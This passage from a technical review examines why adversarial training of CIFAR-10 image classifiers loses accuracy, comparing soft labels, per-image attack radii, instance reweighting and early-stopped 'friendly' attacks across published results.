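Lee and Chung also tested whether better teachers give better soft labels. They compared two robust teachers across five distillation methods, one unsure about the unlearnable images and the other confident about them. The confident teacher was more robust, at 66.10% under AutoAttack compared with 57.71%, but its students averaged 40.68%, while the unsure teacher's students averaged 50.59%. In a separate comparison, a student of the 2024 model at the top of RobustBench reached 44.39% robust accuracy, while a student of a far less robust teacher reached 55.47%.

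If the label-noise account is right, a more accurate and more robust teacher should usually come closer to the true class probabilities and so supply better labels. These results suggest that soft labels help mainly because they don't push the student to be certain about images it can't learn robustly. The label-noise account could still be right if the strong teachers had memorised the CIFAR-10 training images, which would make their confidence on those images a poor guide to the true probabilities.

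Lee and Chung prove that the mechanism they propose can occur in a simplified two-layer network. They prevent the student from using one of the features that identify the class, which makes some training images unlearnable. Hard labels or a confident teacher then lead the student to memorise random noise in those images. An attacker can exploit that noise on new images, which keeps the robust error near 50% or higher, even though the student has learned the other feature. With a low-confidence teacher, the robust error approaches zero. The labels are correct throughout, so this kind of overfitting does not require wrong labels.

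*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) offers another explanation, in which the labels are correct. Some features belong to several classes, as wheels do to cars and trucks. Wheels help a network rule out birds and frogs, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the image shows a car. Once the training loss is low, a hard label penalises even a small amount of support for "truck", so the network relies less on wheels and becomes easier to fool. A soft label can leave some probability for "truck", so the network can keep using the feature.

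To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how much a PreActResNet-18 relied on the same features for different classes when it classified attacked images. The overlap was greatest around epoch 108 of 200, when the network was most robust, and much smaller at the end of training. With distillation, the overlap hardly changed between these two points. This is a correlation, and memorising hard images might itself cause a network to drop shared features.

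A more direct test of the label-noise account would be to ask people to label attacked training images and compare their answers with the soft labels that work best in training. If those soft labels match people's uncertainty, wrong labels would remain a plausible part of the explanation. If they spread probability across the classes much more than people's answers do, soft labels probably help by limiting memorisation.

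## Why do images near the decision boundary suffer most?

Adversarial training normally uses the same perturbation radius for every image, although some images lie much closer to the decision boundary than others. Suppose a model misclassifies one cat photograph after a change of 2/255 and another only after a change of 12/255. At a radius of 8/255, an attack can push the first photograph up to 6/255 past the boundary, while the second stays at least 4/255 short of it. If strong attacks mix the classes, the images that start near the boundary should account for most of the mixing.

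If images near the decision boundary suffer most, the mixture claim is easier to test. Researchers can remove these images, use weaker attacks on them, or change how much they influence the model, and then measure the effect on accuracy. They have tried all three and disagree about which works.

### Why attacks make hard images harder

Hard images, which models learn late or keep getting wrong, often lie near the boundary. Lee and colleagues (2025) use a linear classifier to show why an attack affects them more than easy ones. Let d be the distance of a correctly classified example from the boundary. The model gives the wrong class a probability of 1/(1 + eᵈ), which shrinks as d grows. They measure difficulty by how strongly an example affects the parameters during training (the size of the loss gradient). In this model, difficulty is proportional to the probability of the wrong class if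 all inputs are about the same size.

An attack of size ε moves every example the same distance towards the boundary. For a hard example at distance d₁ and an easy one at a larger distance d₂, the gap in difficulty becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,d_1-\varepsilon}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{\,d_2-\varepsilon}}$$

Lee and colleagues prove that this gap grows with ε while ε is below (d₁ + d₂)/2. For example, with d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 4, the model assigns the wrong class a probability of 27% on the hard example and 2% on the easy one. An attack of size 1 raises these probabilities to 50% and 5%, so the gap widens from 25 to 45 percentage points. The probability grows by a larger factor on the easy example, but it starts so low that the example still has little influence on training.

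The same thing happens in real networks. Lee and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with no attack and with attacks of radius 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, then measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the labels. The error was small at every radius for the 10,000 easiest training images, but rose significantly with the radius for the 10,000 hardest.

### Training on hard images alone

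Lee and colleagues also trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or only the 10,000 hardest images. The table gives accuracy on natural test images.

| Training radius | Trained on the easiest images | Trained on the hardest images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 78.46% | 77.60% |
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 45.47% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% | 32.17% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 19.92% |

Without an attack, the hard images were almost as useful as the easy ones, so most of them must carry real information about their class. Even at a quarter of the usual attack radius, the network trained on them lost more than 30 points of natural accuracy. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 8.68%, compared with 39.56% for the network trained on easy images. That is below the 10% a network would get by ignoring its input, so this one had learned something an attacker could exploit.

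Overlap in pixel space can't explain these results, because an attack at 2/255 moves an image only a small fraction of the distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes. The classes could still mix in the network's internal representations, because a network trained only on hard images may never learn to separate them.

### Removing hard images from the full training set

If the mixture claim is right, removing the images that cross the boundary most easily should improve training. As predicted, Lee and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose by about 1.6 points when they removed the 10,000 hardest images and fell when they removed the 10,000 easiest. Removing hard images also helped less at smaller training radii, as it should if strong attacks make these images harmful.

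Mixing explains the results for natural accuracy less well. Removing the hardest images lowered natural accuracy by about 2.5 points. It should have risen if mixing causes the loss of natural accuracy in adversarial training, as Zhang and colleagues argued. The smaller training set doesn't explain the drop, since removing the 10,000 easiest images hardly changed natural accuracy. The network must have learned something useful about natural images from the hard ones, even though it saw them only in attacked form.

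The gain in robustness also depends on which classes the removed images come from. The hardest images come mostly from five classes: birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs. The PGD-trained network's robust accuracy was 35.98% on these classes and 67.62% on the other five. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% of all images raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, but removing the hardest 10% of each class raised it only to 54.22%.

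That pattern is consistent with the mixture claim, because an attack can make a cat resemble a dog more easily than it can make a ship resemble one. But a simpler explanation is that the network may predict "cat" less often when the training set has fewer cats, which would improve its accuracy on images it used to mistake for cats.

### Features that work only on the training images

Lee and colleagues explain the results by memorisation. They argue that a hard image has no robust feature, meaning no sign of its class that survives an attack, so the network fits it by memorising some peculiarity of that image. The memorised peculiarity withstands attacks during training, but similar peculiarities in new images are easy to attack.

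They turn this into a model with m normal examples and n hard ones. Normal examples have a robust feature, while hard examples have a memorised feature in its place. Both kinds also have many fragile features, which point to the right class but which an attack can reverse. Adversarial training gives the fragile features no weight and divides the rest so that

$$\frac{\text{weight on memorised feature}}{\text{weight on robust feature}}=\frac{n}{m}$$

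On new images, the memorised feature is only as reliable as a fragile one. Adding hard examples therefore lowers robust accuracy on both normal and hard test images. Natural accuracy falls on normal test images but rises on hard ones, because a fragile feature still helps when there is no attack. Overall natural accuracy rises if n³ ≤ βm³, where n and m are the numbers of hard and normal examples and β is the strength of a fragile feature relative to a robust one. With 10,000 hard and 40,000 normal examples, a β of only about 0.016 is enough. This would explain why removing hard images lowers natural accuracy.

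Lee and colleagues assume much of what their model is meant to explain, in particular that memorised features become fragile on new images. Their proof also requires the classifier to have a constant offset that favours one class. Without this offset, changing n only rescales the classifier's output and leaves its accuracy unchanged.

Lee and colleagues' main test of the assumption compares a network trained on all 50,000 images with one that never saw the hardest 5,000. Under attack, the first network reached up to 100% accuracy on those 5,000 images and the second got 0%. Networks handled easy images fairly well even when they hadn't trained on them. The 100% is good evidence of memorisation, but the 0% is less surprising, because the hard images were ones that networks kept misclassifying without any attack. A network that had never seen them was bound to do badly.

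Unlike the mixture claim, this account explains both changes in accuracy. It also doesn't depend on the attacked images resembling another class.

### Softer labels for harder images

Since hard images help natural accuracy, Lee and colleagues keep them and make their labels less certain. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing, works as follows:

1. Train normally for 90 epochs and count how often the network misclassifies each natural image.
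2. Rescale the counts to a difficulty score s, from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest.
3. For the rest of training, give the correct class a probability of 1 − (1 − λ)s and share the remainder equally among the other classes.

With λ = 0.5, the setting for CIFAR-10, the hardest image gets a label of 50% for its own class and about 5.6% for each of the other nine. An image with a score of 0.2 keeps 90% for its own class. Networks usually start to memorise hard images when the learning rate drops, and training switches to the new labels ten epochs before that.

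The next table compares this with other treatments on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is measured under Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack similar in purpose to AutoAttack.

| Treatment | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PGD training | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Remove the hardest 10% of images | 86.44% | 52.56% |
| Soften every label equally | 86.96% | 51.99% |
| Give harder images less weight in the loss | 86.10% | 53.20% |
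| Soften the labels of harder images more | 87.13% | 54.03% |

Softening all labels equally, by the same average amount, achieved almost nothing, so the benefit depends on which images get the softer labels. On CIFAR-100, the method raised robust accuracy from 27.36% to 29.33% with no loss of natural accuracy. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, the gain was smaller, from 54.08% to 55.19%.

The attack on hard images is as strong in the last row as in the first. Full-strength attacks on these images therefore need not reduce robustness, provided that the model isn't trained to be certain about them. The new labels also don't depend on which class an attacked image might resemble, since the label for a hard cat image gives "ship" as much probability as "dog". If the main problem were that attacked cats resemble dogs, a label that gave "dog" more probability than "ship" should work better, but Lee and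 colleagues didn't try this.

### Giving each image its own radius

Another option is to weaken the attack on images near the boundary. Liang and colleagues, who blame mixing on the use of one radius for all images, set the radius by each image's margin, meaning its distance from the boundary. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a network with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255.
2. For every image that this network classifies correctly, estimate the margin with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat and stops as soon as the prediction changes.
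3. Sort these images by margin. The nearest 40% all get a radius equal to the largest margin in their group, the next 30% get their group's average margin, and the farthest 30% get the smallest margin in theirs.
4. Give misclassified images a radius of zero, so that the new network trains on them unaltered.

With these radii, an attack on the first network can move every image in the nearest group to the decision boundary, but not far past it. It can move roughly half of the middle group across the boundary, and none of the farthest group. Far images still get a stronger attack than usual, since even the middle group's average margin is slightly above 8/255.

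Measuring margins takes a lot of compute, so in the experiments Liang and colleagues used the network's highest class score as a substitute. Images with a score of up to 2 got a radius of 5/255, those between 2 and 6 got 10/255, and those above 6 got 15/255.

A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had 85.32% natural accuracy, compared with 83.50% for ordinary adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose from 52.69% to 55.58% under 20-step PGD, but only from 47.67% to 48.49% under AutoAttack. On SVHN, natural accuracy rose from 92.47% to 93.45%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.12% to 52.13%.

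Only part of these gains comes from the radii. The method also penalizes a high probability for any wrong class, and trains the network to match the class scores of a second network that was adversarially trained at 6/255. To test the radii separately, Liang and colleagues kept the rest of the method but used the same radius for all correctly classified images, and robust accuracy was lower.

They also varied the settings for the nearest group. Changing its radius from 3/255 to 7/255 raised robust accuracy under PGD by only about half a point, from 55.16% to 55.69%. Enlarging the group had a much larger effect. Raising its upper limit from a score of 2 to 4 lowered robust accuracy from 55.58% to 52.13% and raised natural accuracy from 85.32% to 87.71%. So a gentler attack on the nearest images lowers robust accuracy only slightly, but the loss grows quickly as more images get it.

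MMA training, the earlier method of Ding and colleagues, chooses the radius more precisely. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the current model's prediction and trains on the resulting image, which lies on the decision boundary. To find it, MMA runs PGD at an initial radius and then searches by bisection along the line between the natural image and the attacked one. If the first attack fails, the search continues further out, up to a maximum radius. Like the method of Liang and colleagues, MMA trains on misclassified images without attacking them.

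As the model improves and an image's margin grows, MMA attacks that image with a larger perturbation. Once the margin reaches a set limit, the image drops out of the loss, so training concentrates on images that are still close to the boundary, even though their perturbations are small.

### More weight or a weaker attack?

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) came soon after the mixture claim, from the same group, and seems to conflict with it. Its method, GAIRAT, keeps the attack at full strength and gives images near the boundary more weight in the loss.

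They argue that even large networks don't have enough capacity to fit every attacked image, so training should devote it to the images that determine where the boundary goes. More images withstand the attack as training proceeds. They think these safe images then outweigh the few vulnerable ones and cause robust overfitting.

GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps, κ, for which the network still classifies it correctly. With K steps in total, one version of the weight is

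$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\left(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

where λ controls how evenly the weights are spread. With λ = 0 and ten steps, an image that the network misclassifies from the start has a weight of almost 1. One that withstands five steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that withstands all ten has about 0.00005, so training practically ignores it. The weights take effect only after an initial period of ordinary adversarial training, since distances from the boundary mean little before then.

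GAIRAT puts the most weight on the attacked images that cross the decision boundary soonest, so a lasting gain in robustness would have been strong evidence against the mixture claim. The first results showed a large gain, but it did not hold up. For a wide network on CIFAR-10 at the end of training, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 46.73% to 53.76%, while natural accuracy fell by only about a point.

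GAIRAT's robust accuracy fell to 43.89% when Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the network's class scores by ten while computing the attack. This scaling doesn't affect which class has the highest score, but it changes the probabilities and therefore the gradient that PGD follows. The same scaling weakened the attack against ordinary adversarial training, whose lowest robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was still 46.73%.

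Hitaj and colleagues conclude that GAIRAT had partly masked the gradient. The adversarial examples still existed, but ordinary PGD had trouble finding them, even when run for 200 steps. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, found the same weakness in GAIRAT and MAIL, another method that gives more weight to images near the boundary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues themselves acknowledge that GAIRAT works better against some attacks than others.

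MMA doesn't do well under AutoAttack either. Wang and Liu list results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Treatment of images near the boundary | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training with averaged parameters | Same as other images | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| GAIRAT | More weight | 78.70% | 37.70% |
| MAIL | More weight | 79.50% | 39.60% |
| MMA | Weaker attack | 85.50% | 37.20% |

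The figures come from several papers with different training set-ups, so small differences mean little, but the set-ups are unlikely to explain a gap of ten points or more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MMA, which is designed for good average robustness over a range of radii rather than the best result at 8/255. MMA's lower robustness also comes with higher natural accuracy, while GAIRAT and MAIL do worse on both measures.

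An experiment by Lee and colleagues also counts against GAIRAT. When they gave harder images less weight in the loss, robust accuracy under a strong attack rose by 1.4 points.

### Changing the attack on boundary images only

In their 2026 paper on robust alignment, Wang and colleagues tested the disagreement more directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, leaving misclassified images unattacked as MMA does. They defined boundary images as correctly classified images that an attack of 0.8/255 could make the model misclassify. They then reduced the attack on these images to 0.8/255 or removed it, while attacking the other correctly classified images at full strength.

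Robust accuracy hardly changed, but natural accuracy improved when the attack was suitably weak. Weakening the attack on all the other images instead sharply reduced robustness.

This is some of the best evidence that full-strength attacks on boundary images do harm, because the images stay in the training set and only the attack changes. It also resolves the puzzle in Lee and colleagues' results, since removing hard images discards what the network could learn from them about natural images, while attacking them more gently keeps it. But the gentler attack did not improve robustness, which is harder to reconcile with the mixture claim. If these images moved the boundary to the wrong place, weakening the attack on them should have made the network more robust too.

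The threshold is only a tenth of the usual radius, so the boundary images may be a small share of the training set. If so, changing the attack on them might not affect robustness much, whatever the mechanism. The results also suggest why GAIRAT and MMA do badly under AutoAttack. Most of a network's robustness seems to come from strong attacks on images farther from the boundary. GAIRAT gives many of those images almost no weight, and MMA weakens the attack on every image with a margin below 8/255, a much larger group than the images within 0.8/255.

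Wang and colleagues think that fully attacked boundary images contain no pattern that the network can apply to new images, so training on them only makes the boundary more complicated. Their method therefore uses a weak, fixed attack on boundary images. It also makes two randomly altered copies of each image, attacks both and blends the results. The network's prediction for the blend should match the blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies.

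### Does the attack really carry these images far?

Wang and Liu measured how much a perturbation changes a network's class scores. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they took the squared difference between the scores for the natural and perturbed versions, then averaged it separately over the perturbed images the network got wrong and those it got right. For a network trained on natural images and tested only with random perturbations, the scores changed more for the images it got wrong. For a PGD-trained network tested with a 20-step PGD attack, the scores changed less for the images it got wrong. The two tests differ in both training and type of perturbation, so only the second shows how much an attack changes the scores of these images.

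So in a robust network, the images that an attack flips are not the ones whose scores it moves furthest. Many of the flipped images probably start so close to the boundary that a small change is enough. This doesn't fit well with the idea that strong attacks move boundary images deep into another class, at least once the network is robust. Attacks may move images much further early in training, when Zhang and colleagues expect mixing to do the most damage. Su and colleagues found such larger movements in naturally trained networks.

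Wang and Liu go further and conclude that adversarial training learns hard images too well. They argue that it teaches the network to ignore the perturbation completely, so nothing pushes the boundary away from these images. But they measured test images, which the network had never trained on, and a small change in scores doesn't show that it had learned anything about them. Their count of successful attacks also includes images that the network gets wrong without any attack, and these images may have lower scores to begin with.

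The remedy is to make the class scores change evenly as the perturbation grows, so that halfway to the attacked image, the scores are halfway between those for the original and attacked images. This method and the one from the robust alignment paper can both be added to ReBAT, the earlier method against robust overfitting. The table gives results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

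| Method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| ReBAT with evenly changing scores (2025) | 82.63% | 51.00% |
| ReBAT with robust alignment (2026) | 82.76% | 51.65% |

Both methods improve both measures by less than a point. The 2025 method treats all images alike, so its gain is weak evidence about hard ones. The 2026 method weakens the attack near the boundary, but some or all of its gain could come from the blending.

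## Does stopping the attack early solve the problem?

On CIFAR-10, stopping the training attack early raises natural accuracy by two to four percentage points but lowers robust accuracy under AutoAttack by two to three. Zhang and colleagues proposed this method in 2020 to solve the mixture problem and called it friendly adversarial training. They reported that robust accuracy stayed competitive, but they tested mostly with PGD, which doesn't reveal most of the drop in robust accuracy.

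Like the methods that give each image its own radius, friendly training uses weaker attacks on images near the decision boundary. It doesn't require measuring distances beforehand, because the attack stops when the prediction changes.

### Choosing a milder example

Standard adversarial training looks for the permitted perturbation with the highest loss. Friendly adversarial training looks for the one with the lowest loss that still fools the model by a set margin:

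$$\tilde{x}_i=\arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\ L(\theta,\tilde{x},y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,\tilde{x},y_i)-\min_{y}L(\theta,\tilde{x},y)\ \ge\ \rho$$

Here x̃ can be any image within the perturbation radius of xᵢ. The constraint requires the loss on the correct label yᵢ to exceed the loss on the model's most probable label by at least the margin ρ. With cross-entropy, this difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities, so if ρ is 0.1, some wrong class must be at least 1.1 times as probable as the correct one.

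In a two-class problem, the model would assign the correct class a probability of about 47.5% on the chosen example. The loss would be 0.74, far below what a standard attack might reach.

If no permitted perturbation fools the model, training uses the one with the highest loss, as usual. The two methods therefore differ only on images that the model misclassifies either before or after an attack.

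### How the attack stops

Finding the exact minimum would be difficult, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it by stopping PGD early. Their algorithm, PGD-K-τ, has two settings. K is the maximum number of steps, and τ is the number of extra steps the attack may take after the model first makes a mistake. It works as follows:

1. Start from the natural image.
2. Check the model's prediction for the current image.
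3. If the prediction is wrong and no extra steps remain, stop and train on this image.
4. If the prediction is wrong and extra steps remain, use one up.
5. Take an ordinary PGD step and go back to step 2, unless the attack has already taken K steps.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) states the rule as min(t₀ + τ, K) total attack steps, where t₀ is the number of steps after which the model first makes a mistake. With K = 10 and τ = 1, an image that crosses the boundary on the third step gets one more step, for a total of four. Setting τ = K gives standard PGD. With τ = 0, the attack does not change an image that the model already misclassifies.

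Zhang and colleagues treat τ times the step size as a stand-in for ρ. The match is loose because the first is a change in pixel values and ρ is a difference in loss. Their usual step size is 0.007, so after the last correctly classified image, the attack can change each pixel value by at most 0.007 × (τ + 1), which is 0.007 for τ = 0 and 0.028 for τ = 3. The whole radius is 0.031, so a τ of 3 hardly limits the attack on an image that starts close to the decision boundary.

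The attacks lengthen as training proceeds, even without a schedule. Early on, a step or two is often enough to fool the model. As the model becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to cause a mistake, so the training examples get harder. Zhang and colleagues found that the average number of gradient computations per image rose gradually, with a small jump each time they lowered the learning rate. The average stayed well below the fixed number used in standard adversarial training, which saves compute. However, their main runs also used a schedule. In the basic version, τ started at 0 and rose by one at epochs 50 and 90.

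### What the risk bound leaves out

Zhang and colleagues justify the milder examples with an upper bound on adversarial risk, the probability that some permitted perturbation makes the model wrong. They prove that this risk is at most the average loss on natural images plus an average loss on attacked ones. If the model can be fooled on an image, the second average uses the loss on the mildest misclassified version, plus ρ. If it can't, the average uses the loss on the version where the loss is highest.

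The proof relies on each error counting once, however confident the model is. Any loss that is at least 1 on every misclassified example therefore gives an upper bound on the number of errors, even when it is computed on the misclassified adversarial example with the lowest loss. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is one such loss. The corresponding bound for TRADES always uses the highest loss, so it is looser.

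A tighter bound does not necessarily lead to a better model. The tightest possible bound is the risk itself, but it gives training no gradient to follow because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the number of errors the same. The bound also includes the loss on natural images. The TRADES version of the algorithm has a term for natural images, but the basic version trains only on the output of the early-stopped attack. The theorem holds for any dataset, including one whose classes are too far apart to mix, so it is not evidence for the mixture claim.

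### The original results

Zhang and colleagues first varied τ from 0 to 10 on a small network and a ResNet-18, training at 8/255 and repeating each run five times. Natural accuracy fell significantly as τ increased. Robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off at a τ of about 2, so they recommend values from 0 to 3.

That levelling off occurs partly because five steps of 0.007 in the same direction use up the whole radius, so a τ of 8 allows little more than a τ of 4. But natural accuracy kept falling beyond a τ of 2, which suggests that the later steps did some harm without making the network more robust, at least against the attacks tested.

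The table gives their results for wide networks on CIFAR-10. The test radius was 0.031 throughout.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard PGD | 87.30% | 45.80% |
| Early-stopped PGD, 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% |
| Early-stopped PGD, 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| Early-stopped TRADES, 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% |
| Early-stopped TRADES, 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% |

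At 8/255, early stopping raises the natural accuracy of standard training by two points. It also raises robust accuracy by 0.33 points, but that is less than the standard deviation between runs (0.41). With TRADES, early stopping raises natural accuracy by 1.7 points and lowers robust accuracy by about 0.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues copied the baseline figures from earlier papers, which may have used different training settings. For TRADES, they also tested the published model themselves, this time starting each attack from a random point. The published model had 57.18% robust accuracy and the early-stopped version at 8/255 had 56.65%, so copying the baseline figures didn't cause the small drop in accuracy.

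An early experiment suggested that stopping the attack sooner can reduce robustness, and the measured loss depended on which attack was used for testing. Zhang and colleagues added early stopping to MART, a variant of adversarial training that puts more emphasis on misclassified images. Natural accuracy rose from 83.62% to 86.40%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD fell only slightly, from 58.24% to 57.89%. Accuracy fell more, from 53.67% to 52.28%, under the C&W attack, which raises the score of the best wrong class relative to the correct one instead of raising cross-entropy.

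### Training at a larger radius

An attack can be strong because its radius is large or because it continues after the model misclassifies the example, and the runs at 16/255 help separate the two. Early-stopped PGD at 16/255 gave nearly the same natural accuracy as standard adversarial training at the usual radius, and four more points of robust accuracy under PGD. In the same paper, standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 collapsed at about this radius, so a large radius alone doesn't seem to be enough to make training fail.

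With early stopping, a larger radius mostly lets the attack reach images that start further from the boundary, without pushing them much further past it. The harm therefore seems to come from combining a large radius with an attack that continues past the boundary. The experiments with τ = 3 support this, since robust accuracy began to drop at training radii above 0.09. Each step in those runs was a tenth of the radius, so the three extra steps also got longer as the radius grew. Zhang and colleagues suspect that mixing had returned.

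One reason for caution is that the attacks in the runs on wide networks were milder than their radius of 16/255 suggests. They took at most ten steps of 0.007, and the radius is about 0.063, so a pixel value could reach the limit only if its first nine steps all went in the same direction.

The other reason is that both standard and early-stopped training did badly under the C&W attack once the training radius exceeded about 0.075. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to PGD and C&W following different gradients and so finding different adversarial examples. But PGD may instead have become worse at finding adversarial examples, as it did with GAIRAT, which would make robustness at large radii look better than it is.

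### Does the advantage survive AutoAttack?

AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, is a better test for this kind of problem. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, found that some attacks failed badly on certain models, but at least one of the four always worked well.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists one model from the friendly training paper. It is very slightly more robust than the original TRADES model of the same size (53.51% robust accuracy compared with 53.08%) but has no advantage in natural accuracy (84.52% compared with 84.92%). *RobustBench* doesn't specify which version of friendly training produced the model, but the model's natural accuracy is closest to that of the versions trained at 16/255.

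Even that small gain is hard to attribute to early stopping. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) retrained TRADES with only the weight decay changed, a setting that controls how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero. Over five runs, a network of the same size averaged 85.49% natural and 53.94% robust accuracy, both higher than the friendly model's.

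Pang and colleagues also tested early-stopped attacks. They used the same settings for every run, trained at 8/255 for 110 epochs, and kept the version of each network that did best under ten-step PGD. Their comparison uses no baseline results copied from other papers, and robust overfitting should affect it much less than it would affect a comparison of networks at the end of training. Following Zhang and colleagues, they raised τ by one at two points during training, which are listed in the second column.

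| Network | Training attack | Natural | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | Full | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| ResNet-18 | Early-stopped, epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| ResNet-18 | Early-stopped, epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| ResNet-18 | Early-stopped, epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Full | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
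| WideResNet-34-10 | Early-stopped, epochs 40 and 70 | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Early-stopped, epochs 40 and 100 | 88.25% | 55.49% | 49.44% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Early-stopped, epochs 60 and 100 | 88.81% | 56.41% | 49.81% |

Natural accuracy still improves in all six runs that stop the attack early, but robustness falls. The drop is at most about one point when measured with PGD, but 1.9 to 2.8 points with AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues' main tests would not have detected most of this drop.

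These results support only part of the mixture claim. Full-strength attacks reduce natural accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues argued. But if mixing put the decision boundary in the wrong place, milder attacks should also have improved robustness, and they reduced it. The gain in natural accuracy isn't specific evidence of mixing either, because training with a smaller perturbation radius produces a gain too.

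Early stopping may still be a good way to raise natural accuracy. Lowering the TRADES penalty from β = 6 to β = 1 gains 3.7 points of natural accuracy but loses 7.5 points of robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, a much worse trade-off than early stopping, which gains 1.7 points and loses 0.6. Under AutoAttack, early stopping loses more robust accuracy for each point of natural accuracy gained. In Pang and colleagues' figures, the best case for ResNet-18 gains four points of natural accuracy and loses 1.9 points of robust accuracy, and the trade-off for the wide network is closer to one for one. A fairer test would compare early stopping with training at a smaller radius that gives the same natural accuracy.

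### Starting with weaker attacks

Curricula reduce the conflict by using weaker attacks early in training, which fits the idea that strong attacks do the most damage when the network has learned little.

Cai and colleagues, who add PGD steps as training proceeds, originally reported that their method raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.18% to 69.27%. Almost all of that gain disappeared in the later comparison with standard training. They also mixed weaker attacks into each batch because, they argued, a network trained only on stronger attacks loses its robustness to weaker ones.

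Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) proposed a curriculum called dynamic adversarial training, which measures difficulty differently. Zhang and colleagues describe it as using a first-order stationary condition, which measures how close an attack has come to a point where no small permitted change would raise the loss further. Training starts with attacks that stop well short of such a point and later uses attacks that come closer. The method reached 85.03% natural accuracy and 48.70% accuracy under 20-step PGD, about four points lower and two and a half points higher, respectively, than friendly training at 8/255. Both this curriculum and that of Cai and colleagues require someone to decide when the attacks should get harder, which early stopping partly avoids.

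Croce and colleagues list the independent early-stopping method of Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner at 86.84% natural and 50.72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary PGD training gave 86.07% natural and 52.19% robust accuracy for a network of the same size. The training settings differ, but early stopping again has slightly higher natural accuracy and lower robustness, as friendly training did.

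Pang and colleagues tested starting with a weaker attack by itself, raising the radius steadily from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs and using the full attack from then on. For ResNet-18, natural accuracy rose by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 48.17% and 48.48%, compared with 48.51% when training used the full attack throughout. The wide network gained at most 0.7 points of natural accuracy and lost up to 0.5 points of robustness.

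Strong attacks in the first epochs don't seem to do lasting damage at the usual radius. They can at a much larger one, since Ding and colleagues' run at 24/255 failed without a gradual start. If a gentle start of up to 20 epochs achieves almost nothing, the three or four points that early stopping adds for ResNet-18 probably come from later in training, when early stopping mainly affects the images that the network still gets wrong under attack. That agrees with the finding that using weaker attacks only on boundary images raises natural accuracy.

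### Adding milder examples to the strong ones

A network can be trained on both mild and strong examples. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) run the full ten-step attack but also save the first version of each image that the network misclassifies. They then train on both this milder version and the final one. Saving the milder version takes only one extra pass through the network.

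They combined this with two existing remedies for robust overfitting. One is temporal ensembling, which penalizes the network for departing from its average past predictions. The table shows the effect of adding the milder examples to temporal ensembling for a ResNet-18, averaged over five runs and measured at each network's best epoch.

| Dataset | Natural accuracy, without → with milder examples | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack), without → with |
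| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.11% → 83.99% | 49.99% → 50.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.43% → 58.78% | 26.19% → 25.99% |
| SVHN | 89.17% → 91.58% | 45.81% → 45.37% |

Natural accuracy rose by about two points on each dataset, while robust accuracy changed by less than half a point. With the other remedy, which perturbs the network's parameters, natural accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 57.65% to 62.50%, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.6 points. That version also added temporal ensembling, which on its own lowered natural accuracy. Hameed and Buesser had first tried adding unaltered images, which also raised natural accuracy but lowered robustness.

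The mixture claim does not easily explain this result. All the full-strength examples are still in the training set, and adding milder ones would not remove any conflict between them and the natural images. A simpler explanation is that training only on strong examples gives the network too few images that resemble unattacked ones. However, each image now counts twice, so some of the gain could come from the extra examples.

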